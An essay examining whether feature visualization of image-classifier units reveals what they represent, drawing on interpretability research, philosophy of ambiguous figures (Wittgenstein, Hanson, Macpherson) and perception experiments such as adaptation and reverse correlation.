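# Does feature visualization show what a network represents or what it can be pushed to see?

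## What feature visualization does and what is claimed for it

Feature visualization is a set of techniques for studying artificial neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one part of a network and generates an image that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. These images can look like tangles of fur and eyes, honeycombs, or nested curves. Researchers often interpret such an image as a picture of what that part represents.

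*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces a precedent for the idea to brain research in the 1950s. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at a certain angle. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel could try only the stimuli they had thought of, but a computer can work out a preferred stimulus from scratch for an artificial network, because every connection in the network can be inspected.

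### Networks, layers and units

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each of a fixed set of categories, such as "banana" or "Siberian husky". It computes these scores through a stack of layers, each containing many small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below, and in most networks of this kind a negative sum then becomes zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training consists of running labelled photographs through the network and gradually adjusting the weights until the correct categories tend to get the highest scores.

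A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a pattern in the top left corner has the same effect as one in the middle. The neurons that share a set of weights form a channel. A "unit" can be either a single neuron or a whole channel. For a channel, researchers usually reduce the activations at all positions to one number, such as their average.

Much of the work on feature visualization concerns one convolutional network, Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, where it set a new record (*Going deeper with convolutions*, 2014). It takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels and has 22 layers with adjustable weights. One of its earlier layers, which researchers call mixed3b, has 480 channels, each with a neuron at every point of a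 28 by 28 grid. The network became the usual test case partly because of its size. The introduction to a 2020 series of articles in Distill, an online machine learning journal, put it at around 10,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one by one.

### The search for an image

The procedure behind feature visualization is activation maximization. It usually starts from an image of random noise. The computer runs this image through the network and reads off the activation of the chosen unit. Next it calculates the gradient, which gives, for every colour value of every pixel, how much the activation would change if that value went up slightly. It then shifts all the values a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and begins again with the altered image:

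x_new = x_old + ε · (gradient of f at x_old)

Here x is the image, f(x) is the unit's activation for that image, and ε sets the step size. Activation maximization changes the image while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) took 2,560 steps.

A search for high activation alone tends to end in patterns of noise that mean nothing to a human viewer. Nearly all versions therefore add a regularizer, a penalty or constraint that steers the search away from such images. The full problem is then to find

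x* = argmax over x of [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

"Argmax" means the image that maximizes the expression in brackets. That image, x*, is the visualization. R(x) is the penalty, which grows as the image becomes less acceptable by some chosen standard, and λ sets the penalty's weight. At λ = 0 only the activation matters, and as λ grows the search trades more activation for a lower penalty. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used this form with a simple R, the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme colours.

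In one case the resulting picture is exactly a portrait of the unit. Suppose the activation is just w·x, each pixel value times its weight, all added up. The weights w have one entry per pixel, so one can display them as an image, which is known as the unit's filter. Making an image ten times more intense would make the activation ten times larger, so the comparison is fair only between images of equal length, say length 1 (the squares of the pixel values add up to 1). For these, w·x equals |w| cos θ, where |w| is the length of w and θ is the angle between w and x. The cosine is greatest when the angle is zero, that is, when x points the same way as w. The best image is therefore

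x* = w/|w|

which is the filter itself, scaled to length 1. With only two pixels and weights (3, 4), |w| is 5, the best image is (0.6, 0.8), and it produces an activation of 5, while the image (1, 0) produces 3. The squared penalty leads to the same picture: w·x − λ|x|² is largest at x = w/(2λ), the filter again at a different contrast.

A linear unit's activation for any image is |w| times the overlap between that image and the unit's best image, x*. So x* and |w| are enough to predict the unit's response to every image.

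This is not guaranteed for a unit deep in a network. Between the pixels and the unit are many layers that cut off negative values, and some that keep only the largest of several neighbouring activations. The gradient therefore varies from image to image, and as Simonyan and colleagues point out, a linear formula holds only approximately, near a particular image. For example, a unit's activation might be the larger of w₁·x and w₂·x, where the two filters show unrelated patterns (at right angles to each other) and have lengths 5 and 4.9. The best image of length 1 is the first filter's pattern, which gives an activation of 5. It contains no trace of the second filter, although an image of that pattern gives an activation of 4.9. A search that started near the second pattern would settle there and miss the first.

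Only experiments can show how often real units are like this, and early results were encouraging. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximization. Erhan and colleagues started the search from nine random images for each unit and were surprised that the searches mostly arrived at roughly the same pattern. But their images were tiny, with handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12. When they enlarged the patches to 20 by 20, the searches no longer settled on a single pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked because the data were simple.

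### From 2009 to 2026

Erhan and colleagues studied networks trained without labels. Simonyan and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply the method to classifiers trained on ImageNet, making an image for each category by maximizing that category's score. Two years later, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), all at Google, brought the technique to a wide public with a blog post, *Inceptionism*. They turned noise into images of bananas, and reported that this worked only once they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. They also proposed using such images to check what a network has learned. One network's images of dumbbells always included a muscular arm, which suggested that it had not learned to separate the object from the person lifting it.

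Much of the later work tried to produce better-looking or more varied pictures. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) aimed to show the different types of image that excite a single unit, and other work from that year searched only among the outputs of a trained image generator. The 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert brought these approaches together, published visualizations of every channel in GoogLeNet, and released the code.

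The method is still in use. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran it on three convolutional networks and on a vision transformer, a newer design that relates all parts of an image to one another. The transformer's pictures were more diffuse. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) discusses it as a way to inspect a network that counts bacterial colonies. Several recent papers visualize features from a sparse autoencoder instead of units of the network itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a few active features drawn from a large set. *SALVE* (2025) does this for image classifiers, and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) does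 it for a network that processes images of patients' neurons. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, extend the approach to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They judged their results by eye because the field still has no accepted measure of how interpretable a picture is.

The basic formula has changed little. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) states the problem as a criterion minus λ times a regularizer, much as Simonyan and colleagues did. Some papers depart from this, such as *VITAL* (2025), which matches the pattern of activations that real images produce instead of maximizing activation.

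### What researchers claim for the pictures

Erhan and colleagues wrote cautiously that a pattern that maximally excites a unit could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". Later descriptions are often bolder. According to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, optimization can be a powerful way to understand "what a model is really looking for". *SALVE* describes the synthesized image as revealing the visual pattern that a feature "has learned to detect". *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a critical study of the method, collects such statements in an appendix.

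The word "really" in the 2017 claim contrasts feature visualization with a simpler technique, searching a collection of photographs for those that activate the unit most. These photographs, called dataset examples, show how the unit responds to the sort of input it normally gets, but they are hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues observe that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, it may be responding to the bird or to the branch. Researchers usually look at the top nine images, which may show only one of several things that activate the unit, and the most informative image may not be in the collection.

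Synthesis seems to avoid the problem of the branch that appears in a photograph only because birds sit on branches, since a synthesized image should contain a branch only if drawing it raised the activation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) make this argument in *Zoom In* about a group of units in Inception-V1 that respond to curves. Maximizing the units' activation reliably produces images of curves. They write that this "establishes a causal link", since everything in the image was added to make the neuron fire more.

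This causal argument is largely right, though the regularizer and the starting image may also contribute to the result. But it applies equally to the noise that an unconstrained search produces. Every speck of that noise is there because it raised the activation, yet hardly anyone concludes that the unit represents the noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe such patterns as a kind of cheating, ways to activate neurons "that don't occur in real life". So the causal link cannot explain why the image of a curve is a better guide to the unit than the image of noise. The reason is presumably that the unit also responds to curves in photographs, which the visualization alone does not establish.

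The 2017 article warns that optimization generally yields a single, extreme example, and that even a genuine example can mislead by showing only one facet of what a feature represents. Dataset examples have an advantage here because they can cover the whole range from weak to strong activation. The article concludes, "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding." *Zoom In* likewise treats the method as one of seven lines of evidence about the curve units, which also include dataset examples and synthetic images of curves.

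### Three statements that a picture may support

Suppose activation maximization, applied to some unit, produces an image full of curves. A researcher might take it to support any of these statements:

- This image drives the unit.
- The unit detects curves in ordinary images.
- The unit represents curves.

You can easily check that the image drives the unit by feeding it to the network and reading off the activation. But a high activation is compatible with almost any account of what the unit normally does. Szokalski and Modrzejewski drove one channel of Stable Diffusion to an activation of 14.3, compared with a normal range of 3 to 5, using an image that mixed fragments of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts activity in the human brain. The synthesized image raised the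 predicted response of a face-selective area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. According to the paper, this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

A unit detects curves if, across the images it ordinarily receives, there is usually a curve when it fires, and it usually fires when there is a curve of the right sort. *Curve detectors*, an article from the same Distill series, asks whether "superstimuli", its word for these extreme images, are representative of a neuron's behaviour. A unit could respond to curves when it fires most strongly but to something quite different at the weaker activations that make up most of its activity. The article concludes that nothing can replace looking at the unit's responses to real images.

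The claim that a unit represents something is stronger still, because whatever represents something can also misrepresent it. The first visualization of one unit in the 2017 article looked like the top of a dog's head, eyes included. Further images, optimized to differ from one another, suggested fur texture instead, and the dataset examples broadly fit that description. But one of those examples was a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The unit's response to the spoon is a mistake if the unit represents dog fur, but correct if it represents a certain brownish texture. The activation and the visualizations are the same in both cases, so choosing between the two descriptions requires some account of what gives a state its content, which philosophers disagree about.

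Whether feature visualization shows what a network represents therefore depends on two inferences. The first is that if an image activates a unit, the unit detects that kind of thing in ordinary images. The second is that the unit represents what it detects. What evidence, beyond the picture, would justify each inference?

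## Philosophical arguments from ambiguous figures

The most obvious evidence about a visualization is how it looks, but that depends partly on the person looking at it. An image that looks like a dog's head therefore doesn't establish that the unit responds to dogs' heads. Philosophers have studied this dependence on the viewer through ambiguous figures, which people can see in two or more distinct ways although nothing on the page changes.

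The best-known ambiguous figure is the duck-rabbit, a drawing of a head with two long projections on the left, which are either the bill of a duck facing left or the ears of a rabbit facing right. The website Wittgenstein's Logic of Language traces the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's version to a drawing in Joseph Jastrow's *Fact and Fable in Psychology* (1900). The Necker cube, which a Swiss crystallographer published in 1832, shows the edges of a transparent cube without indicating which face is nearer. According to Illusions Index's *Necker Cube*, the cube seems to flip between pointing down and to the left and pointing up and to the right, and a viewer can also see it as flat lines. The physicist Ernst Mach contributed a simpler figure, a square standing on one corner, which people usually see as a diamond at first but can also see as a tilted square.

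### Seeing and seeing-as

Wittgenstein's main discussion starts at section 111 of "Philosophy of Psychology – A Fragment", which older editions of his *Philosophical Investigations* print in Part II. He first distinguishes two uses of the word "see". You might describe or draw what you see. You might also say that you see a likeness between two faces. The likeness is not another line or patch of colour in the faces, and another person could see both faces just as clearly and miss it. *Wittgenstein's duck-rabbit.2* (Artefacts of Writing, 2021) quotes his comment in section 111 that what matters is the "difference of category" between these two objects of sight.

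In section 116 Wittgenstein imagines a textbook that prints the same drawing of a box in several places. The text calls it a glass cube in one place and an upturned open box, a wire frame, or three boards forming a corner in others. Readers see the drawing each time as the text interprets it. In section 140 he describes the moment when a new aspect appears as seeming "half visual experience, half thought", so he does not conclude that seeing-as is simply a matter of thinking. *The Content of a Seeing-As Experience* (Voltolini, 2013) also quotes this line.

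People are often unaware that they are seeing something under an aspect. In Wittgenstein's example, as SparkNotes summarizes it, someone who has only ever seen the rabbit says that it is a picture of a rabbit, not "I am seeing it as a rabbit". Only somebody who knows about the duck would describe that person as seeing it as a rabbit.

In *Patterns of Discovery*, first published in 1958, Hanson (1965) extended these ideas to scientific observation. He imagines the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho believes that the sun goes round the earth, and Kepler that the earth moves. Their eyes receive the same light, and they could draw identical sketches. Yet Tycho sees the sun beginning its daily journey, while Kepler sees the horizon turning away from a fixed sun (p. 20). Hanson denies that both men first see the same thing and then interpret it differently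 (pp. 9–10). When the Necker cube flips, he argues, we are not aware of interpreting it as a separate step. He concludes that seeing is, in a sense, "theory-laden" (p. 19).

Hanson connects seeing-as with "seeing that". To see something as an X-ray tube is, among other things, to see that it would smash if you dropped it on stone. Rosenhagen (2019), in *Norwood Russell Hanson's Account of Experience*, explains that on this view a person can see something as an F only if they have some beliefs about Fs. Some of those beliefs may be false, as some of Tycho's beliefs about the sun were.

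Two of Hanson's drawings are especially relevant to feature visualization. One is a head that looks like a bird's among birds and like an antelope's among antelopes. Hanson says the context is "part of the illustration itself" (p. 14). The other is a few lines that make little sense until someone tells you they show a bear climbing the far side of a tree.

Much of Hanson's case rests on how we use the word "see", so it does not establish how strongly beliefs affect visual experience. Some experimental evidence supports an influence of past experience. Glisky and Rose showed people a figure that can look like a whale or a kangaroo. More people saw the whale than the kangaroo, but the difference was smaller among Australians than among Americans.

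### Macpherson's argument

Macpherson (2006), in *Ambiguous Figures and the Content of Experience*, uses ambiguous figures to argue against representationalism, the theory that what an experience represents determines what it is like to have it. Her target is the version on which the relevant content is nonconceptual. A state has nonconceptual content if you can be in it without having the concepts needed to specify what it represents. A newborn baby's experience might represent a triangle, for example, although the baby has no concept of a triangle. The argument runs as follows:

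1. When an ambiguous figure switches, the viewer's experience changes, and not merely their judgement about the figure.
2. If nonconceptual content determines what an experience is like, that content must therefore change too.
3. For some figures, nobody has identified a suitable change in nonconceptual content.
4. Representationalists must therefore either identify one or give up their theory.

In support of the first step, Macpherson points out that a change of judgement is often not enough to produce a switch. You can change your judgement about whether a letter A is tilted without the letter flipping as the diamond does. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you have measured them. Switches can also happen against the viewer's will. A group of equilateral triangles all seem to point the same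 way, and if you get one to point in a new direction, its neighbours change with it. Switching is therefore quite unlike ordinary judgement, though it could still be some special, automatic kind of judgement.

The third step does not apply to the duck-rabbit or the Necker cube. There can be a duck shape without a rabbit shape, so an experience could represent one and not the other. But every square is a regular diamond (one with equal sides and equal angles), and vice versa. If a state represents whatever causes it under good conditions, or whatever it has the function of indicating, as some theories hold, it is hard to see how an experience could represent the square without also representing the diamond.

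Perhaps the two experiences differ in some other property they represent. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke suggested that seeing the figure as a square represents symmetry about lines through the midpoints of its sides, while seeing it as a diamond represents symmetry about lines through its corners. Macpherson objects that you can see the figure as a square while concentrating on its diagonals. A lopsided figure can also switch between looking like a kite and looking like a distorted square, although it has no symmetry.

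Another proposal is that only the experience of seeing the figure as a square represents right angles. It draws on a finding by the psychologists Ferrante, Gerbino and Rock that people recognize a right angle accurately when its sides look close to horizontal and vertical, but not when the angle looks tilted. However, the proposal can't explain a figure that switches between a parallelogram and an irregular diamond, because that figure has no right angles.

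Macpherson also considers whether viewers impose their own up-down and left-right axes on a figure. A corner points up relative to one set of axes, while two of the sides run straight up relative to another. This explains all the troublesome shapes, but it also seems to predict switches that don't happen. If people can impose tilted axes on any figure, the letter A should switch as well.

### Replies to Macpherson

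In *Ambiguous figures and representationalism*, Raftopoulos (2011) defends an account of this last sort. He argues that perception always places a figure within a frame of reference, and that the frame can divide the same figure in different ways, which brings out different properties. On this account, the different ways of seeing each of Macpherson's figures do differ in content.

Raftopoulos still needs to explain why the letter A does not switch. According to Voltolini, he takes Macpherson to be claiming that an upright A and a tilted A look the same. They clearly look different, but as Voltolini points out, they are two figures, whereas a switch is a change in how a single figure looks. Macpherson's paper contains a better answer. She cites the psychologist Stephen Palmer, who holds that some shapes have one "good intrinsic axis". The letter A has one, a square has two equally good ones,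 and an equilateral triangle has three. A single good axis might keep the frame fixed. The rule is imperfect, since an octagon has eight good axes and does not switch. But a theory of content could be correct without predicting exactly which figures switch, so Raftopoulos's account seems a reasonable reply to the charge that there is no difference in content.

Nanay (2009) gives a different answer in *Attention and perceptual content*. He argues that attention changes the content of experience by making it represent the attended property more specifically, in the sense that scarlet is more specific than red. To see Mach's figure as a square, you must represent its angles as right angles. To see it as a diamond, you attend to other features, and since people can attend to only a few properties at once, you probably represent the angles less specifically.

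This explanation also depends on right angles, so it does not extend to the parallelogram or the triangles unless Nanay specifies another property for those cases. A three-by-three grid of squares, in which either the corners and the centre stand out or the other four squares do, poses a further difficulty. Jagnow (2011), in *Ambiguous figures and the spatial contents of perceptual experience*, also defends representationalism but rejects Nanay's account. One of his objections is that attending to just two opposite corners makes all four corners and the centre stand out. Nanay (2011), in *Ambiguous figures, attention, and perceptual content*, replies that attention is not the only influence, and that attending to the two corners presumably activates a grouping of the whole figure. If so, grouping explains part of what he had attributed to attention.

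Voltolini's account centers on grouping. He argues that the parts of Mach's figure really do line up in several ways, and that each experience represents one of them. In *Representationalism and Ambiguous Figures*, Uggè applies a similar idea to the duck-rabbit, arguing that the lines fill space in the same way whether we see a duck or a rabbit, but the represented relations between the parts change.

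Together, these replies considerably weaken Macpherson's argument, though none explains every figure. For feature visualization, it matters more that both sides accept the argument's first step, that the same image can give one person two different experiences. The image alone therefore does not determine what someone will see in it.

### Two responses to one image

None of these philosophers discusses feature visualization, so applying the idea of seeing-as to it goes beyond what they argued. Hanson comes closest to the topic when he says that robots and electric eyes are blind, "however efficiently they react to light".

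A visualization produces two quite different responses. The unit outputs a number, which depends only on the image and the network's weights. The researcher sees the image as something, such as a dog or an eye, and this depends also on what the researcher knows and expects. It is easy to slide from one response to the other:

- This image drives the unit strongly.
- It looks like a dog to me.
- Therefore the unit responds to it as a dog.

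This does not follow. Suppose the image is the duck-rabbit and it drives a unit to an activation of 9. Ann sees a duck and concludes that the unit responds to the drawing as a duck. A moment later she sees a rabbit, and by the same reasoning she concludes that the unit responds to it as a rabbit. The activation stayed at 9 throughout, so her conclusion changed only because her experience did.

"Responds to it as a duck" could still mean that the drawing activates the unit because of features it shares with ducks but not with rabbits. To test this, you could show the network many ordinary pictures of ducks and rabbits. If the ducks produced activations of around 8 and the rabbits around 1, that would be good evidence that the unit responds to the drawing as a duck. If both produced around 8, the unit might be responding to something they have in common, such as a rounded head with an eye.

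Macpherson describes a similar thought experiment, which she takes from the philosopher Alan Millar. A child who lacks the concepts of duck and rabbit is afraid of ducks and curious about rabbits. If the child reacts to the duck-rabbit sometimes with fear and sometimes with curiosity, that is evidence that the child sees it in two ways. The reactions to the drawing are informative only because we know how the child reacts to real ducks and rabbits. Macpherson adds that the child might also be afraid of geese and frogs. A unit that responds to ducks could likewise respond to many other things, so "duck" might describe what activates it too narrowly.

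Such tests work only if some image fits one of the competing descriptions but not the other. Such images usually exist. Pictures of hairless dogs and fur coats, for example, could distinguish a response to dogs from a response to fur. But every picture that contains a square also contains a regular diamond, so no activation could show that a unit responds to one and not the other. If a unit responded to squares resting on a side and not to squares standing on a corner, the difference in activation would show a preference for an orientation.

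Wittgenstein's textbook and Hanson's birds and antelopes also suggest that the words around a visualization can influence how a researcher sees it. When researchers maximize the score for "banana", they know the label before they see the picture, but the label has independent support because training tied that score to photographs of bananas. Units in the middle of a network have no such labels. If someone looks at a few pictures and calls a unit a "dog detector", later readers will see the pictures with that caption and may find it hard to see anything else in them.

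Even the name of a layer could affect what a specialist sees. "Mixed3b" does not describe any object, but specialists can tell from it how deep in the network the unit is. They tend to expect textures in earlier layers and parts of objects in later ones, so they might see the same brown streaks as fur in one layer and as part of a dog in another.

Yamaguchi and Sugio's (2025) account of Hanson's thesis in *Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation* fits this suggestion well. They propose that a theory limits which explanations an observer will consider. Someone who expects a unit to stand for a nameable object may never consider "diagonal strokes of a certain width and colour".

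Expectations can also be helpful. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so it is reasonable to expect a network trained on it to have units that respond to parts of dogs. People can still notice things that a label doesn't mention. In 2015, Google researchers who made pictures of dumbbells noticed that the pictures also contained arms. Researchers could test how much captions and layer names matter by giving different groups of people the same visualizations with different captions and comparing their descriptions.

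### Where the comparison breaks down

Hanson and Macpherson write about experience, which units are not known to have, so seeing-as describes only the researcher's side of the comparison. Saying that a unit "sees a dog" is at most shorthand for a claim about which image features affect its activation.

A unit also does not switch between responses to the same image. In a network like Inception-V1, signals pass in one direction through fixed weights, so the same image produces the same activation every time. Macpherson's argument depends on one figure producing two experiences, which has no counterpart in such a unit. The closest human comparison might be the "aspect-blind" person Wittgenstein imagines, whom *The aspect-blind* (mfok, 2012) discusses. But an aspect-blind person can still see the drawing, so the resemblance is slight. Experiments that show ambiguous figures to whole AI models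 concern the models' answers rather than the activations of individual units.

The duck-rabbit fits two familiar animals about equally well, but many visualizations don't closely fit any familiar object. They contain fragments of fur, eyes and feathers with no clear boundaries between them. Hanson's bear behind the tree is often a better comparison, because viewers see a puzzling pattern as a picture of something after someone suggests what it shows.

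The art historian Ernst Gombrich called the viewer's contribution to a picture the "beholder's share". Briscoe (2018) explains in *Gombrich and the Duck-Rabbit* that this contribution grows as the image becomes more ambiguous or incomplete, so it should be large for many feature visualizations. Researchers also choose regularizers partly because they produce recognizable pictures, so some of the resemblance to familiar things may come from that choice.

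A careful viewer of the duck-rabbit can keep both animals in mind, but nobody has a complete list of the possible readings of a visualization, and asking more people to look at it may not reveal the missing ones. If everyone agreed that a picture looked like a dog, they might agree just because they all know what dogs look like.

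## Experiments with ambiguous figures and visual noise

People can agree that a picture looks like a face without knowing what makes it look that way. They might be responding to a face as such, or only to two dark patches above a third. The philosopher Block explains in *Seeing-As in the Light of Vision Science* why these possibilities are hard to tell apart. People can recognize faces and scenes moderately well at six per second with no advance notice, and better than chance at twelve per second. Expectations have little time to influence perception at that speed, so colours, shapes and textures must be enough to identify a face. Some bundle of these low-level features must therefore be present whenever people recognize a face. Block calls this bundle "recognitionally coextensive" with being a face.

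When a face looks angry to you, your visual system might represent the anger, or only the low-level features that go with anger. You might also see only the features and then judge that the face is angry. Block argues that we need experiments to distinguish these possibilities, because introspection can't. The unit that responded to both dog fur and a brownish spoon raises a similar problem, since dog fur always has some colour and texture.

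### Adaptation as a test

Block's preferred test is adaptation. If you stare at a waterfall and then look at the rocks beside it, the rocks seem to drift upwards. Long exposure to downward motion makes the visual system less sensitive to it, which biases its response towards upward motion. Facial expressions produce a similar aftereffect. A face that is ambiguous between anger and fear looks angry to someone who has been staring at a fearful face, and vice versa. Exposure weakens the response to whatever the visual system was representing, so the aftereffect is a clue to what that was.

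Face aftereffects do not depend entirely on low-level features. Block cites experiments in which changing the low-level features while keeping the expression the same weakened the expression's aftereffect but did not eliminate it. *Face Distortion Aftereffects Evoked by Featureless First-Order Stimulus Configurations* describes studies in which face aftereffects persisted despite changes in size, position and viewpoint.

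Susilo, McKone and Edwards (2010), in *Solving the upside-down puzzle*, measured how much of one aftereffect is specific to faces. They moved the eyes up or down in photographs of faces. Because the eyes, nose and mouth form a rough T, the researchers could make the same change to a letter T by moving its horizontal bar. Participants stared at a face or a T for four seconds, then judged whether another face or T looked longer or shorter. The aftereffect should have transferred fully between faces and Ts if it came entirely from general mechanisms for perceiving shape, and not at all if it came entirely from mechanisms specific to faces.

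With upside-down faces the transfer was almost complete. Only 8% of the aftereffect was specific to faces, compared with 55% for upright faces. If staring at an upright face shifted the appearance of later faces by 10 units, staring at a matching T would shift it by about 4.5. So people seem to represent upright faces both as faces and as arrangements of simpler shapes.

Block points out that no single result can exclude an explanation in terms of low-level features. Turning a face upside down also changes its low-level features, such as the direction in which the eyebrows curve. Researchers still use inverted faces as a comparison, for example in *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics*, but there are other reasons to be careful with them. According to *Visual adaptation and face perception*, a review, inverted faces strongly activate a brain area that specializes in faces,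 so inversion does not exclude face processing altogether. Transfer also depends on which faces are used. Hills and Lewis (2012), in *FIAEs in Famous Faces are Mediated by Type of Processing*, found that aftereffects transferred from inverted to upright famous faces but not the reverse, and that the pattern was different for unfamiliar faces.

Adaptation is useful for Block's purposes only if it affects perception rather than judgement. As evidence that it does, he cites an experiment by Schwiedrzik, Melloni and colleagues, who showed people a grid of lines, asked which way it tilted, and then asked the same about a grid with an ambiguous tilt. People tended to repeat their first answer, an effect known as priming. But the more the first grid tilted one way, the more often they saw the ambiguous grid as tilting the other way. This adaptation was the same whichever answer they had given about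 the first grid, so it depended on the grid's actual tilt and not on their judgement of it. Brain scans linked the adaptation to early visual areas alone, and the priming to a much wider range of areas. This is good evidence about tilted lines, but extending it to faces requires a further assumption.

### Why ambiguous figures switch

Block also attributes the switching of ambiguous figures to adaptation. While one interpretation dominates it suppresses its competitor, but it weakens with time until the competitor takes over. Psychologists call this multistable perception. Block takes three marks of it from the neuroscientists Nikos Logothetis and David Leopold:

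- **Exclusivity.** The viewer does not have both experiences at once, although a transition may contain elements of both.
- **Inevitability.** One interpretation will eventually replace the other.
- **Randomness.** How long an interpretation lasts does not depend on how long earlier ones lasted.

Block argues that if concepts adapted as perception does, a morally ambiguous situation might make people alternate between two verdicts in this way, but he knows of no reports of this. He also describes experiments with pictures in which either the white or the black regions can stand out as the figure. Viewers found white silhouettes of standing women faster, and could keep seeing them for longer, when the pictures were roughly upright, whether or not they knew what the shapes were. These results support Macpherson's premise that a switch changes experience and not just judgement.

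### Seeing an S in random noise

Adaptation can test a specific hypothesis, such as whether people represent faces or T-shapes, but researchers do not always know which hypotheses to test. Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, used a method that requires fewer guesses. They showed people white noise, in which each pixel is random, and asked some to detect the letter S and others a smile on a face. The noise contained neither, but the observers firmly believed they saw what they were looking for.

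From the responses, Gosselin and Schyns worked out what the observers were looking for, using a technique called reverse correlation. For the letter S, it works as follows:

1. Tell the observer that half of the images contain a faint S, although none does.
2. Show thousands of noise images and record a "yes" or "no" for each.
3. Average all the "yes" images and all the "no" images, and subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average.
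4. Display the result as a picture, known as a classification image.

A pixel whose brightness made "yes" more likely comes out bright, while one that made no difference ends up close to zero because it was bright equally often in the "yes" and "no" images. The method works because random noise sometimes resembles an S slightly more than usual, and people say "yes" more often when it does. Gosselin and Schyns recovered an S-shaped template this way, although nobody had put an S into the images.

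To see why averaging reveals the template, suppose the observer says "yes" whenever w·n is above zero, where n is the noise image and w is the template. Each noise image is the sum of a part along w and a remainder at right angles to w. The remainder doesn't affect the answer, so it averages to zero. The part along w is positive for every "yes" and negative for every "no", so it remains when the average "no" image is subtracted from the average "yes" image. In the earlier two-pixel example, with weights of (3, 4) and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the "yes" images average about (0.48, 0.64) and the "no" images about (−0.48, −0.64). The difference, (0.96, 1.28), points in the same direction as the best image, (0.6, 0.8).

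The choice of noise affects what the method can find. Schyns, Zhan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* that white noise requires few assumptions about what people have in memory, but its independent random pixels hardly ever form the clusters of closely related pixels that make up a realistic eye or nose. They therefore also use random faces from a computer model. In one experiment, participants repeatedly chose which of six random faces looked most like a colleague they knew, and rated how similar it was. The results showed that they remembered details such as her thin nose. But the researchers acknowledge that this method can find only the kinds of structure the model can generate. An image prior in feature visualization has much the same benefit and drawback.

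### When averaging fails

An average can also hide the patterns that people responded to. In *Faces in the mist*, Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011) tested 699 students on detecting faces or letters. The students practised with real targets that became harder to see, then looked at 480 images made from dark blobs, not knowing that these were pure noise. They reported a target in about a third of them, and most were convinced afterwards that some had contained one. The instructions told them to expect a target about half the time, so some of their answers may have been guesses.

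When the students were looking for faces, the classification image had scattered dark patches, mostly on the left, and did not look like a face. When the researchers added an oval to every image to show where a face would be, the classification image had dark areas roughly where the eyes, nose and mouth should be. Rieth and colleagues suggest that without the oval, people had seen faces in different places and averaging had blended them. Alternatively, each person might have consistently expected a face in one place, but that place differed from person to person. In either case, people could have been looking for faces even though the average did not look like one.

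Later researchers often put the noise over a blurred picture of a face. According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, this reduces the number of trials from thousands to several hundred. It also means that some of the face in the result comes from the blurred picture.

Seeing faces in noise and seeing the duck-rabbit may be separate abilities. In *No common factor for illusory percepts*, Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues (2023) gave the same people both kinds of task and found no common factor behind their performance. Results from one kind of experiment may therefore not apply to the other.

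### Averages and extreme images

Reverse correlation and activation maximization both produce a picture from a system's responses. Activation maximization searches for a single image that produces an extreme response, while reverse correlation estimates how the response varies across many ordinary samples of noise, none of which needs to produce a particularly strong one.

To apply reverse correlation to a unit, you can multiply each noise image by the unit's activation and average the results. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, this average equals the unit's average gradient over the noise images.

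For a linear unit, the gradient is always the filter, so the average and the best image show the same pattern. They differ for the unit described earlier, whose activation is the larger of w₁·x and w₂·x, where the filters have lengths 5 and 4.9 and are at right angles. The best image contains only the first pattern, while both are visible in the average, with strengths of 2.5 and 2.45. But a linear unit that adds the two patterns, with those strengths as weights, would produce the same average, so the average doesn't show whether the unit needs both patterns or just one.

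Sometimes only the extreme image is informative. If a unit responds equally to a bright line and a dark line in the same position, the two cancel out in the average and leave a blank picture, whereas activation maximization would find one of the lines.

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) applied reverse correlation to artificial networks. They gave a million noise images to a convolutional network that classified handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, then averaged the images it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognize. The network classified most of the noise as 8, but it classified the average of those images as 2.

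Borji and Lin also tested logistic regression, a simpler classifier whose score for each digit is a weighted sum of the pixels. Its averages did not look like digits. But when they used the averages as templates to classify real digits, those from logistic regression were right 47.6% of the time and those from the convolutional network 25.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. So the averages that looked more like digits were less useful for identifying them, at least as templates.

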